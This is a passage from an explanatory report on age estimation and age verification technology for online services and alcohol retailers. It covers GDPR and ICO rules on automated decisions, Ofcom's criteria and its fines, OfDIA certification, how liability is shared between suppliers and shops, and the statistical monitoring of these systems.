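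Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose as well as its technique. The Commission considers that border cameras that infer travellers' age and gender could be high-risk if the authorities use the results to assess the risk that foreigners pose. By contrast, software that checks whether a face matches an identity card falls outside the high-risk rules on biometric identification, because the customer takes an active part.

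The answer will make no practical difference to shops until 2 December 2027, because the EU has postponed the duties for these high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to that date, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*. Until then, EU rules on human involvement in age checks come mainly from the GDPR.

### An appeal decided in seconds

Suppose a social media platform asks a 27-year-old woman for a selfie. The software estimates that she is 16, and the platform locks the account she uses to find most of her work. She appeals. A reviewer looks at the same selfie and the same estimate, and confirms the result after four seconds.

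The lock-out was a solely automated decision because nobody took part before it took effect, and it was significant because she earns her living through the account. The appeal can't change this. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank sets credit limits by algorithm, and a person looks at a case only if the customer objects. The ICO concludes that this process lacks meaningful human involvement. In the EU, the platform would need one of the exceptions in Article 22. In the UK, it could lock the account automatically, but it would have to offer the safeguards, including human intervention.

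It is less clear whether the reviewer provided that intervention. Neither the GDPR nor the ICO's draft sets a minimum time, and a reviewer can read a date of birth on a passport in four seconds. If the ICO's criteria also apply to appeals, the woman could ask whether the reviewer had the authority to unlock her account and knew how often the software misjudges women in their twenties. The platform might well answer yes to both. She would then have to argue that the review was "a token gesture", in the ICO's words, and a single short review is poor evidence of that.

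The platform's record on appeals would be better evidence. Suppose it receives 1,000 appeals, 600 of them from adults. If its reviewers confirm 980 of the software's results, they leave at least 580 adults locked out. This would suggest that the reviewers defer to the software, and the CJEU's reasoning in SCHUFA would then support treating the appeal as automated too. The woman can't see the record, but a regulator could ask for it and could also have the platform request proof of age from a random sample of people whose appeals had failed.

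Her best argument is probably that the platform should have accepted other evidence. The EDPB expects services to offer a viable alternative to people who can't or don't want to use a particular method, and the ICO expects them to consider challenges to the accuracy of their data. If the platform lets her scan her passport, software can match the photograph with her face and unlock the account without human involvement. In the UK, that automated check would come under the stricter rules for special category data, although it is far more likely to get her age right than a second look at the selfie.

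## Relying on the supplier's word: certificates, testing and liability

Suppose a supplier tells a grocery chain that its age estimation software is wrong by 1.5 years on average. On the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, a challenge age of 22 would then clear about 0.4 percent of customers who have just turned 17, so the chain might rely on the supplier's figure and choose 22. If the average error in its shops were really 2.5 years, the software would clear 5.5 percent of these 17-year-olds, about fourteen times as many as the chain expected. Neither the cashiers nor head office would find out, because nobody asks cleared customers for proof of age.

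### What a certificate covers

An independent test or a certificate is better evidence than the supplier's own figures. But the result covers only one version of the software, tested on particular people under particular conditions, and any of these may differ in a shop.

| Fixed during the test | What may differ in the shop | Who can find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software version | A later update, or a lighter version for small devices | The supplier |
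| People in the pictures | Younger customers, or more from groups whose ages the software overestimates | The shop, by testing volunteers of known age |
| Camera and light | A window behind the customer, or a camera mounted too high | The shop |
| Challenge age | A lower setting, or the beer setting applied to vodka | The shop, if the system keeps a log |
| Protection against spoofing | A safeguard that somebody has switched off | Either |

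Performance can also get worse without an update. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance* (2025) describes "model drift", in which the people using a system gradually become less like those in its training data.

Some claims about testing mean very little. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) examines 32 online services, eight of which said that their suppliers had been through independent testing or certification, including tests by NIST. But NIST measures algorithms without certifying them, so even the developer of the algorithm that cleared over half of the 17-year-olds can truthfully say that NIST has tested it.

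Operators also need to know who decided that a product meets a standard. Ofcom's *Vet your vendor* (2026) lists questions for services to put to their suppliers, including whether a method "is certified against" or "does conform to" a standard such as ISO/IEC 27566-1:2025, an international standard for age assurance. A certificate comes from an outside body, while a supplier can declare conformity itself. Ofcom adds that even a certificate doesn't automatically make a service compliant. A buyer should ask which version the certificate covers, and how many 17-year-olds that version cleared at the challenge age the buyer plans to use.

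### Ofcom's four criteria

Online services that must use "highly effective" age assurance in the UK have to judge their systems against four criteria. The table gives the definition of each criterion from Ofcom's guidance and an example of what the supplier's documents can't establish.

| Criterion | Definition | What the service still has to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical accuracy | How well the method determines age in laboratory conditions | Whether its challenge age is high enough for the errors found |
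| Robustness | How well the method determines age in actual use | Which tricks its own users try |
| Reliability | Whether results are reproducible and come from trustworthy evidence | Whether results have changed since launch |
| Fairness | How far the method avoids bias and discrimination | Whether the people tested resemble its users |

A system can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Four of the services that Ofcom examined said their facial age estimation was deterministic, meaning that the same picture always produces the same result. That helps with reliability but doesn't ensure accuracy, because the software could estimate a 17-year-old's age as 26 every time it processes the same picture.

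Ofcom holds a service responsible for making its whole age-check process highly effective, even when the service buys the check from a supplier or relies on one by a phone's operating system or an app store. A service that relies on a device's check must ensure that both the original check and the way the device passes on the result are good enough. This is hard for a website that can't inspect the operating system, and it is relevant to Ofcom's investigation of the device-level checks that Aylo uses for Pornhub.

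Ofcom lets suppliers carry out the tests, but expects services to understand what the tests were and how the suppliers measured the results. The choice of measure can change which algorithm looks better. One indicator that Ofcom suggests for monitoring is the percentage of users whom the system places in the right age group. If each adult held for a further check counted as an error, then in the earlier example of 1,000 customers, the algorithm that cleared over half of the 17-year-olds would score 93 percent, and one of the best algorithms would score 87 percent. The worse algorithm would score higher because it holds fewer adults. The false-positive rate, which Ofcom also lists, would rank the two correctly.

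### What services know about their suppliers

All but one of the 19 pornography services in Ofcom's sample relied only on outside suppliers. The sample isn't representative, but Ofcom could require these services to answer its questions, so their replies show how large operators supervise the technology.

Many services left much of the supervision to the supplier. Thirteen of the 32 said the supplier did the testing. Services that bought their checks typically relied on the supplier's dashboards, regular reports or review meetings to monitor accuracy. Most had thought about obvious ways to trick the checks, but fewer could show that anyone had systematically evaluated the system in real use. Several relied on the supplier's tests for bias without seeing what data it had used. Ofcom concluded that services using suppliers may not be doing enough to check that the product is highly effective.

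The challenge age is the easiest setting for a service to check, yet only 19 of the 29 services that used facial age estimation had one. The most common challenge age was 21, at which the software in the earlier worked example wrongly passed one 17-year-old in ten. Ofcom wants services to base the challenge age on the limits of the software. For example, if tests show a significant risk that the software will overestimate a 17-year-old's age by seven years, Ofcom suggests a challenge age of 25.

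Two pornography services used several suppliers, including one whose software had no challenge age. One service called it a "no threshold model", and the other said that "a multi-layer AI model" gave a yes or no for the legal age. Neither description includes how many 17-year-olds get through. Any system that answers yes or no needs a cutoff, and here the supplier has set one that the service can't see or change. Ofcom would accept an alternative to a challenge age only if the service can show that it reduces false passes equally well.

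Privacy is one reason services know so little. Some told Ofcom they had chosen an outside supplier partly to receive minimal information about the check. That protects users from the service, but a contractor could still lose their data. About 70,000 Discord users may have had photographs of their identity documents exposed in an incident involving 5CA, a contractor that used them to review age-related appeals. A service therefore has to check its suppliers' security as well as their accuracy.

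### When the check doesn't work

In December 2025, Ofcom fined the pornography company AVS Group £1 million over its age checks. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd's compliance with the duty to prevent children*, each AVS website had either no age check or an ineffective one for at least four months. The company described its photo-upload check as age verification, but the check had no liveness detection, so a child could pass by uploading a picture of an adult.

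Even software that judged every face's age perfectly would have let the child in, because the face in the photograph was an adult's. A tester could have found the problem in a few minutes by trying a photograph of someone else.

Antoniou (2026), in *Ofcom fines AVS Group GBP 1 million over children's access to pornography*, describes the fine as the clearest signal yet that Ofcom has moved to active enforcement. Ofcom gave the company 72 hours to comply or face a penalty of £1,000 a day, and fined it another £50,000 for ignoring a request for information. Biometric Update's *Porn site operator fixes liveness detection for age verification after Ofcom fine* reports that AVS later improved its liveness detection on "certain websites". Under Ofcom's guidance, AVS would have been responsible for the check even if a supplier had designed it.

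By comparison, Ofcom (2026) fined another pornography company, 8579 LLC, £1.35 million in February for having no age checks at all. Ofcom also considers how long a breach lasted and how much the company gained from it, so the two fines don't set a standard amount for each kind of breach, but they do suggest that buying an ineffective check offers little protection. By July 2026, Ofcom had fined seven providers and opened 23 investigations covering 88 adult services.

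When an age check fails, the supplier and its customer may disagree about who is at fault. A British and Irish association for law and technology told Ofcom that pictures of a video game character could reportedly fool the face checks on Reddit and Discord. AVPA, the suppliers' trade body, told Ofcom that attacks with game avatars or fake driving licences typically succeed only where a service has disabled or weakened key safeguards. If AVPA is right, a service needs to know which safeguards the supplier had switched on during testing and whether its own system still uses them. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties*, for services that publish pornography themselves, requires a written record of how the service or its supplier uses age assurance, which could help to settle such disputes.

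### Trusting the register

Shops in England and Wales that accept digital proof of age for alcohol get more reassuring advice. OfDIA, the government's digital identity office, says that independent auditors regularly check every service on its register. It designed the system so that businesses "do not need to conduct extensive assessments of the underlying technologies themselves".

It is sensible for a corner shop to rely on certification, because it has nobody who could audit software, and it would be wasteful for thousands of shops to commission the same audit. Shopkeepers already trust passports without checking how the passport office issues them. Digital verification is easier to certify than age estimation, since it relies on an identity that someone has already checked against documents, and the result shouldn't depend on how old the customer looks.

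However, OfDIA warns that registration doesn't show that a service complies with the alcohol licensing conditions. It tells licence holders to satisfy themselves that the service's overall design meets their legal responsibilities, and expects them to use contracts to make sure it keeps meeting them.

OfDIA's *What are the certification requirements for digital verification services* (2026) explains that one company may verify a customer's identity, another may turn it into a proof of age, and a third may hold that proof on the customer's phone. Only the company that verifies identity can have a certificate for the "medium" level of confidence that the law requires. A shopkeeper who finds the phone app on the register must still find out who verified the customer's identity. The certificates won't mention alcohol by default, and OfDIA has no plans for an alcohol-specific code, though it has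 begun work on a possible code for age verification in general.

The trade body AVPA raises a more practical objection in Biometric Update's *OfDIA guidance limits alcohol age checks to certified UK digital ID providers*. It describes a "little brother problem", in which a child goes to the supermarket with an adult's phone and PIN, and wants the statutory guidance to set a minimum standard for checking that the phone belongs to the customer. Until then, a shop can test its own system without technical knowledge by having an employee try to buy a bottle of wine with a phone and PIN borrowed from a colleague. If nothing in the process compares the employee's face with the phone owner's, a teenager could do the same.

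Retailers may also trust one of a supplier's products because another has a good reputation. Some companies on the government's register also sell age estimation, which the register doesn't cover. A grocer therefore can't tell from the register how often a supplier's cameras clear 17-year-olds.

### Who answers for a faulty machine

The 2024 consultation asked how the Licensing Act should divide responsibility if shops used digital identities and other technology. The answers published in *Alcohol licensing* were split:

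- 36 percent wanted additional responsibility for suppliers of faulty or inaccurate technology.
- 26 percent wanted to leave the Act alone, so that the licence holder commits the offence and contracts settle what the supplier owes.
- 22 percent wanted licence holders to have a duty to ensure that the equipment is accurate and fully functioning.
- 16 percent chose "other", and some of them wanted duties on both sides.

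Respondents could tick only one answer, so the figures don't show how many would have accepted a shared duty. The arrangement for digital proof of age is closest to the second option. OfDIA says licence holders have the same duties as before and expects them to manage their suppliers through contracts.

A supermarket chain can insist on a contract that provides advance notice of updates, access to error rates and compensation for faults, while a corner shop probably has to accept the supplier's standard terms. Even under a good contract, a shop that loses its licence can recover only money from the supplier.

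There is a good case for sharing responsibility according to who can prevent each fault. A supplier can test an update before releasing it, but it can't stop a grocer from moving a checkout next to a window. If only one of them were liable, the other would have less reason to take its own precautions, such as testing the update or checking the light. Faults in the settings are harder to assign because either side may have caused them, and without a log of who changed what, a court would have little evidence to decide who was responsible.

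A due diligence defence complicates this, because it protects a business that took proper care to avoid an offence but committed one anyway. A shop that has always followed a certified device can produce the certificate, the sales log and a written policy, whereas a cashier's judgement usually leaves no record. A cautious manager might therefore tell staff to follow the device exactly, including on green lights, because departures from it would be harder to explain. The Cumbria sergeant quoted earlier already treats using the device as evidence that a shop is taking all reasonable steps.

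The defence could also discourage testing. Suppose two shops use the same software, which wrongly passes 5 percent of 17-year-olds as adults, although the supplier claims 1 percent in its brochure. One shop tests the software, discovers the true rate and disputes the claim with the supplier. The other keeps the brochure on file and does no testing. If both then sell cider to a 17-year-old, the first shop's records can be used to prove that it knew about the problem, while the second can say that it relied on an expert. Courts and licensing authorities could avoid rewarding the second shop by asking what each shop did to test the system on its own premises and how it responded to the results.

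A shop may also rely on its supplier's view of the law. Contrary to OfDIA's advice, AVPA believes that the text of the 2026 Order would at least permit shops to use age estimation to decide whom to ask for a digital proof. It also points out that a government blog would be weak authority if its advice conflicted with the legislation. AVPA may be right on both points, but any court case would be against the shop.

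### Monitoring and an off switch

The supermarkets that tried Yoti's software in 2022 were enthusiastic about it but didn't want to leave it unattended. The Retail of Alcohol Standards Group recommended regular monitoring in the shops themselves. A configuration fault that stopped two of the trials for five weeks was noticed only once the software was in live use. Staff went back to checking ages by hand while Yoti investigated, and the system went through a full quality test before it restarted.

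The simplest thing to monitor is how many customers the software holds. Ofcom similarly advises online services to track the share of users who pass and investigate if it is unusually high or low. Comparing operators isn't much use, because their customers differ. On the pornography services in Ofcom's sample, the share who passed ranged from 44 to 96 percent. A shop can learn more by comparing today's figure with last month's.

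In the example of 1,000 customers, one of the best algorithms would hold about 180 at a challenge age of 25. If somebody set that age to 21 by mistake, it would hold about 110. Chance alone would rarely move the number by more than 25, so the shop could spot the mistake the same day. But if the software began to clear 10 percent of 17-year-olds instead of 2 percent, and treated adults as before, it would hold only four fewer customers, too small a change for anyone to notice.

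Finding that kind of fault requires testing the system on people whose ages are known. A shop where age estimation is legal could ask fifty 18-year-olds to take a test on its own cameras. Suppose the supplier claims that the software estimates only 1 percent of 18-year-olds to be 25 or over, and the shop decides to complain if three or more volunteers get such an estimate. If the claim is true, the shop has about a 1 percent chance of complaining wrongly. If the real rate is 10 percent, it has an 89 percent chance of catching the problem. A test with fifty volunteers can therefore expose a system that is much worse than claimed, although it is too small to prove that a system is excellent. The shop would need to repeat the test after a software update or a change to the cameras.

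The retailers also recommended the remote off switch mentioned earlier, with staff taking over the age checks. The shop needs to decide beforehand what result would make it use the switch, and who may do so on a Saturday night. It also needs enough staff on duty to take over. A shop that has cut those jobs to pay for the cameras would have to stop selling alcohol at its self-checkouts or leave the faulty software running.
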